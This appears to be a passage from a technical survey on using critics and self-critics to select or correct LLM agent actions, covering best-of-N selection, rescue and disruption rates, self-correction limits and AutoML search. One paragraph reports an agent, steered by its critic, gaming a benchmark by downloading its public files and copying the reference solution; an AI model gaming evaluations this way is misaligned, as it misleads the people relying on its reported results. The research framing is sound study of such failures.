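*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Even when every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, and the overestimate grows with the number of options. With the same random error, the highest-scoring of four equally good actions is overestimated by 0.10, and the highest-scoring of sixteen by 0.18. A developer who judged the system by its critic's scores would conclude that generating more proposals always helps.

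Scoring the chosen action a second time would remove this bias if the second score's error were independent of the first's, but it wouldn't correct an error that the critic makes every time, such as scoring decisive-looking clicks too high.

Checking the scores against outside judgements is better, but the usual check, correlation across all answers, can mislead. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined a model that scored chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which looks respectable. But when the model had to choose the best of four answers to the same prompt, it achieved only 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice.

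Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts tend to get good answers and others poor ones, so a judge whose scores reflect this will seem accurate even if it cannot distinguish between two answers to the same prompt. Among answers to a single prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the scores were so coarse that two-thirds of the pairs were tied. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, comparing the answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%.

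These were chatbot answers, but the same confusion can easily arise with an agent's actions. A critic may give high scores on easy pages and low scores on hard ones. Its scores would then follow V(s), the chance of success from a given page, and a developer who checked them against final outcomes would find a good match. But the critic is used to choose among the actions available on one page, and that choice depends only on the differences in advantage between those actions.

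### The theorem in practice

The experiment that Bhandari and colleagues published in November 2026 comes close to a practical test of these ideas. In their method, turn-level best-of-N sampling, a stronger model picks one of the agent's N proposed actions at every step. They used the performance difference lemma to work out when the method must help. Apart from a factor for discounting later rewards, their result is

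J(with critic) − J(without) = the expected sum of (g − ε) over the steps of an attempt with the critic.

Here g is the expected value of the best proposal minus V(s), which is the gain available from the list. The selection error ε is how much worse, on average, the critic's pick is than the best proposal.

Suppose the software draws three independent proposals on the restaurant page, some of which may be the same. The best of the three is worth 0.779 on average, compared with 0.66 for a single proposal, so g is 0.119. A critic that picked at random would get an action worth 0.66 on average, so its ε would also be 0.119 and it would gain nothing. To improve on this, the critic has to beat a random pick from the agent's own list, on average, over the situations it leads the agent into, but it doesn't have to find the best action.

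Bhandari and colleagues did not measure any action values, so they couldn't check g and ε directly. They measured the success rate instead. Two agents attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent has to solve problems by typing commands, four times each. One agent was Qwen3.6-35B, from Alibaba, and the other was the larger K2-Horizon-375B, from Bhandari and colleagues' own institute. At each step, the critic read the task, everything the agent had done so far and the list of proposals, but not the agent's private reasoning. Its instructions were to pick the action most likely to make "correct, genuine progress". These are the pass rates, calculated from the number of successful attempts out of 356:

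| Agent | Critic | No critic (%) | Four proposals (%) | Eight proposals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Kimi-K3 | 47.5 | 53.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 47.5 | 52.5 | 52.2 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | Kimi-K3 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 77.2 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 |

All eight combinations with a critic did better than the agent alone. Any one gain of four or five points could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all of them are. If the gains are real, the lemma implies that the critics beat a random pick on average.

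Doubling the number of proposals can't make the best one worse, so in any given situation g can only rise or stay the same. But in three of the four rows, the pass rate fell slightly when the list grew from four to eight, though the drops are small enough to be chance. The eight-hour limit on each attempt may be part of the reason, since Qwen3.6-35B ran out of time in 4.4% of attempts with eight proposals, compared with 2.0% without a critic. A longer list also gives a critic more chances to make a mistake, which would raise ε along with g.

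With this method, the models wrote between 3.6 and 8.7 times as much text per attempt as the agent did alone, depending on the combination.

The critics also changed which situations the agents reached, as in the example of the search box and the map. With eight proposals, an average attempt took about 34 to 37 steps, compared with 65 to 70 without a critic. The critics tended to choose commands that edited files or ran tests over commands that only read something, and several chained commands over a single one. An agent that works in half as many steps often reaches situations that were rare in its old attempts. The change turned out well here, but scoring the critics' choices on recordings of the old agent could not have shown that.

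Attempts with better conduct did not always succeed. Bhandari and colleagues had another model check 360 attempts at 36 of the harder tasks for 28 kinds of bad behaviour, such as repeating a failed command or writing tests that can't fail. Even among failed attempts, those with a critic showed fewer of these behaviours, with an average of 6.8 instead of 8.9 for Qwen3.6-35B and 2.7 instead of 3.9 for K2-Horizon-375B. The checking model was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two critics, so it may have shared some of the critics' preferences.

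The critics made both agents tidier and quicker, but only the weaker agent, Qwen3.6-35B, submitted fewer wrong answers. Its share of attempts that ended in a wrong submission fell from 44.9% to 34.6%. For K2-Horizon-375B, that share hardly changed over the full set of tasks, at 20.2% without a critic and 20.9% with eight proposals. Its gain came from attempts that would otherwise have stopped before the agent submitted anything, mostly because it had reached the limit on how much text it could read.

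Shortcuts don't explain why the critics raised the pass rate. A model that reviewed all 2,300 successful attempts flagged 0.7% of those with a critic as cheating, compared with 0.9% of those without one. In one attempt, however, the critic led the agent to cheat. The task was ambiguous, and the critic chose an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public files, then kept choosing actions that downloaded them and read the reference solution. These were excellent steps if judged only by the chance of passing. The theorems guarantee improvement only in whatever counts as success, and here a pass counted even though the agent had copied the answer.

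### The same method with a self-critic

Two months before that experiment appeared, Kang and colleagues tested almost the same method, but in their main experiments TMAX-9B judged its own proposals. Without a critic, TMAX-9B passed 50.0% of its attempts at a set of terminal tasks.

| Critic | How it judged | Four proposals (%) | Eight proposals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B itself | Whole list at once | 49.3 | 51.0 |
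| TMAX-9B itself | Two at a time | 54.4 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole list at once | 64.6 | 68.0 |

Picking a proposal at random is the same as having no critic, so it would also give 50.0%. When TMAX-9B judged the whole list at once, its choices were about as good as random ones. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the pass rate by 18 points when choosing from lists that the same agent had written, so the lists did contain good proposals. In the theorem's terms, g was large, but the self-critic's ε was nearly as large. Comparing two proposals at a time recovered about a quarter of the stronger critic's gain.

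This is better evidence for self-critics than Gao and colleagues' rewinding experiment, because TMAX-9B had to choose before seeing what any action did. Kang and colleagues also tried pairwise self-judgement in seven further combinations of model, task set and software. The pass rate rose by 1.3 to 5.6 points in six of them and stayed the same in the other. A model can therefore often choose better than at random among its own proposals, at least when it compares them in pairs.

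Letting a model choose among its own attempts can also do worse than picking one at random. When TMAX-4B, a smaller version of the model, chose among three finished attempts, the pass rate fell from 38.8% to 34.7%. The difference is only a few tasks, so it may be chance, but the theory doesn't rule out a real drop.

The pass rate stayed the same in only one combination, TMAX-27B on 23 programming tasks with three attempts at each. The agent passed 17.4% of its attempts (12 of 69) both with and without the self-critic, but with the critic the number of tasks it solved at least once rose from six to eight. Because the same 12 successes were spread over more tasks, the agent must have succeeded less often on some tasks it had solved without the critic. Three attempts per task are too few to tell whether the critic caused those losses, and the average pass rate doesn't show them.

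## When a correction does more harm than good

An average pass rate can stay the same, as TMAX-27B's did, even when a critic makes some failing attempts pass and some passing attempts fail. Researchers have to count the two separately to decide whether a critic is worth using.

### Counting rescues and losses

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, do this by running an agent on the same tasks twice, once alone and once with a critic that can step in. Each task falls into one of four groups:

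| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | A | C (rescued) |
| Succeeds alone | B (spoiled) | D |

From these counts they calculate three rates for N tasks:

- The failure rate p = (A + C)/N is the share of tasks that the agent fails alone.
- The recovery rate r = C/(A + C) is the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes.
- The disruption rate d = B/(B + D) is the share of the agent's successes that the critic turns into failures.

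The critic adds C successes and removes B, so the success rate changes by (C − B)/N. Since C = p·r·N and B = (1 − p)·d·N,

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is above zero when p > d/(r + d).

Suppose the booking agent fails 40 of 100 bookings without a critic. A critic fixes a quarter of the failures, which is 10 bookings, and ruins a fifth of the successes, which is 12. The success rate falls by 2 percentage points. At these rates, the critic helps only if the agent fails more than 44% of the time. If the agent failed 60 bookings, the critic would fix 15 and ruin 8, a gain of 7 points.

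A critic with accurate verdicts can still lower an agent's success rate, because the result also depends on what the agent does after the critic steps in. Suppose a critic flags 90% of failing attempts and 10% of successful ones. Stepping in rescues 10% of the flagged failing attempts but spoils 80% of the flagged successful ones. The share of all failing attempts rescued, r, is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the share of all successful attempts spoiled, d, is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the agent fails 30% of the time without the critic, its success rate drops by 2.9 percentage points, even though 90% of the critic's verdicts are right.

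The formula counts only outcomes, so it applies equally to a self-critic and to a separate model.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues tested a critic that was a separate model, Alibaba's very small Qwen3-0.6B. They trained it on 7,636 steps from recorded attempts and labelled each step by whether the whole attempt succeeded. On tasks it had not seen, the critic reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. This means it had a 94% chance of giving a higher failure score to a random step from a failing attempt than to a random step from a successful one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

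When the critic estimated the probability of failure at above 0.6, the software intervened. In one version, it undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. In the other, it left the action in place and added a warning that the action might lead to failure, without giving a reason. It could intervene up to three times per attempt.

Three agents tried 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from several sources, 30 GAIA tasks and 202 household tasks in ALFWorld. These are their average success rates when the software used the critic's scores without further adjustment:

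| Tasks | Agent | No critic (%) | Undo (%) | Warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
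| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

Undoing actions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score on HotPotQA by 26 points but did not lower GLM-4.7's. The critic intervened about equally often for both, 2.78 and 2.50 times per task, so the difference probably lies in how the agents responded. MiniMax-M2.1 tended to get stuck in loops of undone actions, and the share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

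The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B with warnings on the household tasks. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that chance would produce a gain this large 1.4% of the time. But this was the best of four versions they tried, and allowing for that would raise that probability to almost 6%.

All the losses examined began in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one case, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent, Qwen-3-8B, had the right answer at once, but the critic raised an alarm. The agent then started a search, which set off another alarm, and ran out of steps without answering. Alarms that prompt a search can also help. When the question was whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, the agent's first guess was wrong, and the alarms led it to research that corrected the guess.

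Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how agents respond to correction, not how well the critic predicts failure. Judging by their own figures, the critic's alarms were also a problem. In one run, Qwen-3-8B alone answered 58 of 100 questions correctly, but when the critic was added, it intervened three or more times on 78 of the 100. The critic must therefore have interrupted the agent on at least 36 questions that it could answer alone. AUROC measures only how well the critic ranks failing attempts above successful ones, so a critic with a high AUROC can still raise far too many alarms.

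In a further test on the same questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 57% correctly on its own, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the software stepped in equally often but at random. Raising the alarm level from 0.6 to 0.7 brought the score with the critic to 54%, still lower than without it. One reason may be that the critic learned to predict how the whole attempt would end. If an earlier mistake has already made failure likely, undoing a reasonable last action won't help.

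In one variation with self-critique, the separate critic still decided when to step in, but the agent's own model wrote an explanation in place of the standard warning. With adjusted critic scores, this raised Qwen-3-8B's result from 49.7% to 54.0%, still short of 57.0%. MiniMax-M2.1's result fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. A more detailed critique can therefore disrupt an agent more than a vague one.

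### What perfect prediction would add

A critic that never interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded has a disruption rate of zero, so its gain is p·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this limit by counting interventions only in attempts that failed without the critic. On HotPotQA, undoing actions would then raise success from 57.0% to 64.7% for Qwen-3-8B, from 70.3% to 75.0% for GLM-4.7 and from 64.0% to 68.0% for MiniMax-M2.1. Even perfect prediction would turn only 11% to 18% of the failures into successes, because retrying one action usually didn't save the attempt.

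Letting each agent finish two attempts and keeping the better one would do more, with success rates of 68%, 77% and 75%. These figures also assume a perfect judge, but this one judges attempts after they finish, so it can't disturb them. When two attempts at a task had different outcomes, the actual critic picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. These are too few cases to show that it did better than guessing.

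The gain from a second attempt also shows that results vary without a critic. If keeping the better of two attempts raises Qwen-3-8B from 57% to 68%, as many as 11 tasks in 100 fail the first time and succeed the second, and about as many do the reverse. A critic with no effect would therefore still seem to rescue some attempts and spoil others. The difference between rescues and losses is still a fair measure of a critic's effect, but r and d may both be too high.

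### Testing a critic on fifty tasks

On tasks that the agent has already tried with and without the critic, the condition p > d/(r + d) always correctly shows whether the critic helped, because it only restates the counts. It is useful when the rates measured on a few tasks are used to predict the critic's effect on others. Vasudev and colleagues propose a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before using a critic more widely.

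They tried this with Qwen-3-8B on 50 household tasks. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the critic had a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The critic should help if the agent fails more often than

0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82,

which it does. The expected gain is

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045,

or 4.5 points. The measured gain from undoing actions was 4.7 points, and the difference is only rounding. The critic destroyed more than half of the agent's successes and still came out ahead, because there were so few successes to lose.

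The full test of 202 tasks confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. The agent failed 94.2% of these tasks. With the pilot's recovery and disruption rates, the formula predicts a gain of 8.1 points, but the actual gain from undoing actions was 2.1 points, or 1.1 with adjusted scores. The pilot's disruption rate was a rough estimate because it seems to rest on only about 16 successful attempts.

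Recovery and disruption rates measured on one kind of task can also be misleading for another. Over HotPotQA and GAIA combined, Vasudev and colleagues report a recovery rate of 25% and a disruption rate of 15% for GLM-4.7, which implies that the critic should help when the agent fails more than 38% of tasks. The agent failed 66% of the GAIA tasks, yet all four versions of the critic lowered its score. With only 30 tasks, those drops could be due to chance, but they don't support using the combined rates.

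The same caution applies to their advice not to step in during the first two steps. Waiting until after the fifth step reduced the harm on HotPotQA but removed the gain on the household tasks. Qwen-3-8B completed 5.8% of these tasks with late warnings, the same as without a critic, and 4.3% with late undoing.

### Correcting the same work repeatedly

If a model reviews its work again and again, the same two rates determine where its success rate ends up. Let x be the success rate before a round of correction. The model keeps a share 1 − d of its right answers and repairs a share r of its wrong ones, so the next success rate is

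x′ = x(1 − d) + (1 − x)r.

The success rate stops changing when x·d = (1 − x)·r, which gives x = r/(r + d). If r and d stay the same from round to round, the rate moves towards this level from wherever it starts, so a model that starts above it gets worse. With r = 0.25 and d = 0.20, the level is 56%. A model that starts at 60% falls to 58%, then 57%, while one that starts at 40% rises to 47%, then 51%. This agrees with the condition for a single round, because failing more often than d/(r + d) is the same as succeeding less often than r/(r + d).

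Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive a formula of this form for self-critics. They call the chance of keeping a right answer the confidence level, which is 1 − d, and the chance of repairing a wrong one the critique score, which is r. After t rounds, accuracy is

x_t = L − (1 − r − d)^t · (L − x_0), where L = r/(r + d).

To test this, they measured the two rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. The models were older, such as Llama3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo, and answered single questions instead of acting as agents. In each round, the model saw only the question and its latest answer.

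In a stronger test, Yang and colleagues chose the starting answers so that 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right. After repeated self-correction, Llama3-8B reached the same final accuracy every time, and so lost accuracy when it started with every answer right. That final accuracy also depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked "Are you sure?" after grade-school mathematics problems, the model gave up more right answers, and its accuracy fell round after round.

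The formula assumes that every remaining error is as easy to fix as the first ones were. Suppose all of a model's answers start out wrong. In each round, it has a 50% chance of fixing each wrong answer in one half of the set, but it can never fix the other half. It also never spoils a right answer. In the first round, r is 0.25 and d is 0, so the formula predicts that accuracy will reach 100%, but it will level off at 50%. The assumption is even less safe for an agent, because earlier alarms stay in its input and can set off more searching and more alarms, as happened to Qwen-3-8B.

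The limit depends on the model and the task. On the logical formulas that Stav and colleagues used, r was about 0.66 and d at most 0.021, so the limit is about 97%. Yang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning self-correction without outside feedback.

### How accurate a judge has to be

An earlier paper, *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the one that studied outdated rubrics), looked for the minimum accuracy a judge needs to improve results. It compared three ways of using a judge, which it calls a discriminator. In re-ranking, the model writes several complete programs and the judge picks one. In iterative correction, the model revises its program for up to ten rounds, guided by the judge's scores. In tree search, the model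 builds programs piece by piece, and the software keeps extending the partial program with the highest score.

One study controlled accuracy by using an artificial judge that had access to the correct results but reversed its score a set share of the time. Tree search did worse than the other methods when the judge was right 80% of the time or less, and began to beat them at 90%. Iterative correction usually did no better than re-ranking until the judge was perfect. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

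Chen and colleagues also tested CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model for writing programs, as a self-critic. Given a right and a wrong program, it scored the right one higher in 58.2% of pairs on Spider and 49.4% on Bird, two sets of database questions, and in 62.2% on grade-school mathematics. Its results fell well short of what the simulations required:

| Tasks | Single answer (%) | Re-ranking (%) | Iterative correction (%) | Tree search (%) |
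|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 62.3 | 57.5 | 51.7 | 55.5 |
| Bird | 16.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Mathematics | 39.4 | 39.7 | 10.2 | 41.0 |

Accuracy fell to 10.2% because CodeLlama-13B gave more weight to a program's wording than to whether it worked. When it revised a program, it often copied the original and added an explanation in ordinary English. The new version no longer ran, but the model gave it a higher score because the explanation shared words with the problem. Accuracy rose to 42.2% when the software rejected programs that didn't run and showed the model the results of those that did, so the model was no longer judging from internal knowledge alone.

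Even with a better judge, correction could replace a right program with a wrong one. Chen and colleagues trained a separate judge that was given execution results. They then examined 37 Spider questions that, with this judge, re-ranking answered correctly and iterative correction did not. In 15 of these, iterative correction had already found a right program but replaced it with a later, wrong one that the judge scored higher.

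The 90% figure is now mainly of historical interest. It came from one older model writing programs, with a simulated judge that made random errors. Real critics' errors often aren't random. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review later work in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* and give no single threshold. They find that search helps most when software can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and programming. When scores are only weakly related to correctness, more searching can make results worse, so they recommend simpler methods in those cases, such as re-ranking.

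No single level of accuracy is always enough, because the recovery and disruption rates also matter. Chen and colleagues measured how often a right program outscores a wrong one, which is very close to AUROC. The separate critic that Vasudev and colleagues trained reached an AUROC of 0.94, above the 90% mark, but still lowered success on most of their tasks. The accuracy a critic needs depends on how often the agent fails and on what an intervention does to a sound attempt.

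### Stepping in only when needed

Two papers from October 2026 try to use critics only where they are likely to help. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, test a self-critic. Before each action, the software looks at how the agent spreads its probability over the available actions. It calculates

S = H + T.

H is the entropy of those probabilities, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means all actions are equally likely. T is 1 if the two most likely actions are nearly tied and 0 otherwise. If S is above a set level, the software calls the critic, which can replace the action. On the restaurant page, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an H of 0.94, well above the levels of 0.30 to 0.45 that Park and colleagues tried in one set of tests. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, H would be 0.21, and the agent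 would act without a critique.

With Qwen2.5-7B on the household tasks, the agent completed 33.0% of tasks without a critic, 62.0% with a critic called at every step, and 78.3% with a critic called selectively. The selective version also used about a fifth as much text as the every-step version. The 16-point difference between them is about 22 of 134 tasks, which is unlikely to be chance. It fits the idea that critiquing sound actions does harm, as Gao and colleagues also found when they rewound more of an agent's steps.

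However, all three agents also learned during the test, because Park and colleagues kept retraining them on their successful attempts. Retraining without a critic did little, so retraining alone can't explain most of the gain over having no critic. But LAC, another system that critiques every step, reached 74.2% with the same retraining, only about five tasks short of 78.3%. This makes it less certain that constant critique is itself harmful.

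Park and colleagues justify the method with a formula that leaves out harm. They estimate the gain from a critique as the chance that the agent's action is wrong, times the chance that the critic corrects it, times the value of the correction. By this formula, a free critique would always be worth having. Let e be the chance that the action is wrong, G the expected gain from critiquing a wrong action and K the expected loss from critiquing a right one. The full value is then

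e·G − (1 − e)·K,

which is positive only when e > K/(G + K). This is the condition of Vasudev and colleagues applied to a single step, and it gives a reason to leave confident actions alone even when critiques cost nothing. It also shows a weakness of the method, because the agent's uncertainty is only a stand-in for e. An agent that is confident and wrong never receives a critique.

*From Uncertainty to Action*, whose re-runs showed that a model's doubts are a poor guide to the best step at which to intervene, measures the harm directly. On tasks in simulated apps, intervening at a random point lowered the average score of successful attempts with all four kinds of help. With a success counted as 1, the average fell by up to 0.14 for Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, and by up to 0.32 for Qwen3.6-35B. One kind of help was reflection by the agent's own model, which is self-critique in the strict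 sense.

The proposed remedy is a separate program that learns from the re-runs to predict how much the final score would change with help at each step. It steps in only if the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the program disturbs no more than a chosen share of successful training attempts, between 5% and 30%. If it disturbs 10% of successes and each loses 0.32 on average, the disruption rate is only 0.032.

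When the program steps in, the agent's own model writes advice using notes on common mistakes from earlier failed attempts. Both the notes and the timing draw on real outcomes, so the system is not strictly a self-critic. It improved results in all 12 combinations of task set, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average. When it could return to an earlier step after an attempt had ended, Qwen3.6-35B's success on household tasks rose from 52.5% to 78.4%. The limit of 4 to 8 points that Vasudev and colleagues found for perfect prediction is therefore specific to their simple way of undoing actions, and better help can rescue many more attempts. On the app tasks, stepping in once in every attempt lowered the same agent's results by 9.9 points, while stepping in selectively raised them by about one point.

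## Random and systematic error in a critic

Two critics with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose each wrongly rejects the click on the date menu 20% of the time. One does so at random, so it rejects the click in all three of three attempts at a booking only 0.8% of the time. The other always rejects the click on one restaurant site in five, so trying again on those sites never helps.

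A critic's errors are random if they depend on nothing about the action except whether it is good. They are systematic if they depend on something else, such as the site or the wording of the proposal, and so push its judgements repeatedly in the same wrong direction. Most of the causes of misjudgement described earlier, such as the agent and critic sharing an aim, produce systematic errors. *The Critic Can Hurt* compares the two kinds of error in a setting where researchers can measure the result of every possible choice.

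### A search that keeps its best result

The task is AutoML, the automated search for a good machine-learning model. The data are tables, such as census records, and the model has to predict an outcome, such as whether a person has a high income. A configuration specifies the type of model, a way of transforming the data, and the model's settings. The researchers combined eight model types, four transformations and three settings into 96 configurations for each data set, then trained and scored all of them in advance.

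A search lasts eight rounds. In each round, a language model reads the scores of the configurations tried so far, assesses them and picks another to try. The software then reveals that configuration's score on validation data, examples held back from training. After the last round, the software returns the configuration with the best validation score, and the researchers look up its AUC (the AUROC described earlier) on separate test data.

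A poor choice uses up one of the eight rounds but never replaces a better configuration found earlier. The language model receives measured scores, so it is not a self-critic in the strict sense.

The researchers ran four versions of the search on the same configurations:

- With no critic, the software picks an untried configuration at random in each round.
- A second random search makes different random picks, which shows how much two such searches differ by chance.
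- With the real critic, the language model picks.
- An oracle always picks the untried configuration with the highest validation score, which shows how much a perfect critic could gain.

### Worse than choosing at random

The main critic was Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024. It did worse than random search on seven of eight data sets. A typical loss was about 0.03 in AUC, and the largest was 0.245, on the census data set ADULT, where the final AUC was 0.68 instead of 0.93. A simple search rule that the researchers used as an ideal critic gained at most about 0.005 over random search, so the critic's largest loss was about fifty times that gain.

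Other critics did less damage, but not in order of size. The table shows the change in AUC compared with no critic:

| Data set | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Ministral-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT (income) | −0.245 | +0.001 | +0.001 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| Electricity prices | −0.072 | −0.012 | +0.012 | −0.031 | +0.006 |
| JM1 (software defects) | −0.080 | −0.003 | −0.002 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
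| KC1 (software defects) | −0.028 | −0.000 | −0.001 | −0.023 | −0.000 |
| Bank marketing | −0.007 | +0.000 | +0.000 | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Credit risk | +0.006 | −0.005 | −0.012 | +0.006 | −0.001 |

A newer model of the same size as Llama-3.1-8B avoided nearly all the loss, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B still did worse than random search on five of the six data sets. The researchers chose these six partly because Llama-3.1-8B had done badly on them, so the table can't show how common such harm is. The table also includes none of the strongest current models.

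The loss of 0.245 is real, but the critic lost far less in other setups. The loss came from runs in which the model always gave its most likely answer, so the same bad sequence of choices could recur in every run. Each type of model has 12 configurations, so all eight picks could come from a single weak type. In a separate experiment with ten rounds, the same critic lost only 0.0002 on the same data. With 250 configurations and 20 rounds, it gained 0.0003 on ADULT and lost 0.004 on JM1. The researchers enlarged the search space and lengthened the search at the same time, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

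Two further limits make it harder to generalize the results to other critics. The search spaces were small and fixed, and random search already came within 0.01 of the oracle on every data set, so a critic had little room to improve on it. The model also assessed the results and named the next configuration in a single response, so the experiment cannot distinguish a poor assessment from a sound one followed by a poor choice.

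That seems to have happened in one recorded search on ADULT. The critic started with LightGBM, a strong type of model, which scored 0.930. In every later round it repeated that LightGBM had done well, but it switched to other types, and its last choice scored 0.651.

Language models can do better than random search in larger spaces. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two stronger models searched a space of 108,000 configurations for detecting collisions in dashcam video. After 50 experiments, their best average precision was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. For tabular data, however, *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) attributes most of a language model's apparent advantage to the good default configuration it started from. The model's own suggestions added at most 0.4 percentage points in validation and nothing measurable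 on new data.

### Why random errors cost nothing here

If every pick is a random choice among the untried configurations, every set of eight is equally likely by the end of the search. The result depends only on which eight configurations are tried. A critic that picks at random therefore gives the same expected result as a search with no critic, where the software makes the random picks.

Suppose 10 of the 96 configurations are good. Eight random picks find at least one of them about 60% of the time, and so does a critic whose verdicts are pure noise. A critic that steers away from the good ones in half of the rounds, and picks at random in the rest, has only about four useful picks and finds one roughly 36% of the time. If it steers away in every round, it never finds one, so keeping the best result doesn't help.

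This shows only that random errors do no harm compared with random search. A critic that chooses well loses its advantage when random choices replace its own.

To check the theory, the researchers replaced a set share of the simple search rule's choices with either random configurations or the worst untried one. Replacing every choice with a random one lowered AUC by at most 0.005 on every data set, which is about what the rule had gained over random search. Replacing every choice with the worst untried configuration lowered AUC by 0.019 to 0.093, but on most data sets the loss exceeded 0.01 only once 60% to 90% of the choices were replaced this way.

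The search has that tolerance because it needs only one to three good rounds out of eight to get close to the best configuration. The researchers estimate the limit as 1 − k/8, where k is the number of good rounds needed, which gives 63% to 88%. This matches the measured range, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because at the estimated limit a search gets enough good rounds only on average and would still fall short in about a third of runs.

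### How much good advice makes up for misdirection

A real critic gives both good and bad advice. *The Critic Can Hurt* describes this with a simplified model that has three kinds of round:

- In a share q of the rounds, the critic is competent, and its pick is as good as the best of m random picks.
- In a share b, it misdirects the search, and its pick never beats the best result so far.
- In the remaining 1 − q − b, it picks at random.

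A competent round is worth m random picks, a misdirected round none, and a random round one. The average per round is

qm + (1 − q − b) = 1 + q(m − 1) − b.

Random search gets one pick per round, so the critic provides more only if

q(m − 1) > b.

To see that a critic can't help without meeting this condition, let F be the chance that one random pick fails to beat the best result so far. A competent round fails with probability Fᵐ, because all m picks would have to fail. Compared with a random round, the critic changes the chance of an improvement by

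(1 − F) · [q(F + F² + … + Fᵐ⁻¹) − b].

The sum inside the brackets has m − 1 terms, each less than 1, so it is less than m − 1. Therefore, if q(m − 1) is at most b, the change is negative in every round, and the critic makes the search worse.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee a benefit. Suppose every configuration scores either 0 or 1 with equal chance, and that q = 0.3, m = 3 and b = 0.3. Then q(m − 1) is 0.6, twice as large as b. But a competent round finds a 1 with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so a round with the critic finds one with probability

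0.3 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4625,

while a random round does so with probability 0.5. After three rounds, the critic's search has found a 1 in 84.5% of cases and the random search in 87.5%. Extra picks in one round are worth less than picks in separate rounds here, because they often find the same success twice.

The condition becomes more accurate when improvements are rare, because F is then close to 1 and the sum is close to m − 1. In another set of simulations with the same q and m, the critic broke even at b = 0.42 in searches of eight rounds and at b = 0.60 in searches of 512 rounds.

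Nobody has measured q, m and b for a real critic, so although the condition explains why direction matters, a developer can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular model. It suggests that trying several configurations in each round should help, because one piece of bad advice then controls less of the search. The researchers tested this with a deliberately harmful critic on 12 data sets. The critic lowered AUC by more than 0.002 on nine data sets when the search tried one configuration per round, but on only one when the search tried several and kept the best.

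### More reasoning and more votes

If a critic's errors were random, asking it several times and combining the answers would remove most of them. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), an agent explored several paths through a website and followed the one that a model rated highest. It completed 28.5% of 200 tasks when the model judged each page once, and 37.0% when the software averaged 20 judgements. With the true outcome in place of the model's rating, it completed 43.5%. Much of the model's error therefore seems to have been random, but some error remained after averaging.

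Averaging was less useful to Llama-3.1-8B in the AutoML search. In one experiment, asking the model to reason step by step cut its loss on ADULT from 0.278 to 0.041, but it still did worse than random search on three of the four data sets tested. With self-consistency, which takes the most common of several sampled answers (here five per round), its loss on ADULT was 0.071, higher than with a single chain of reasoning. It did worse than random search on two of the four data sets.

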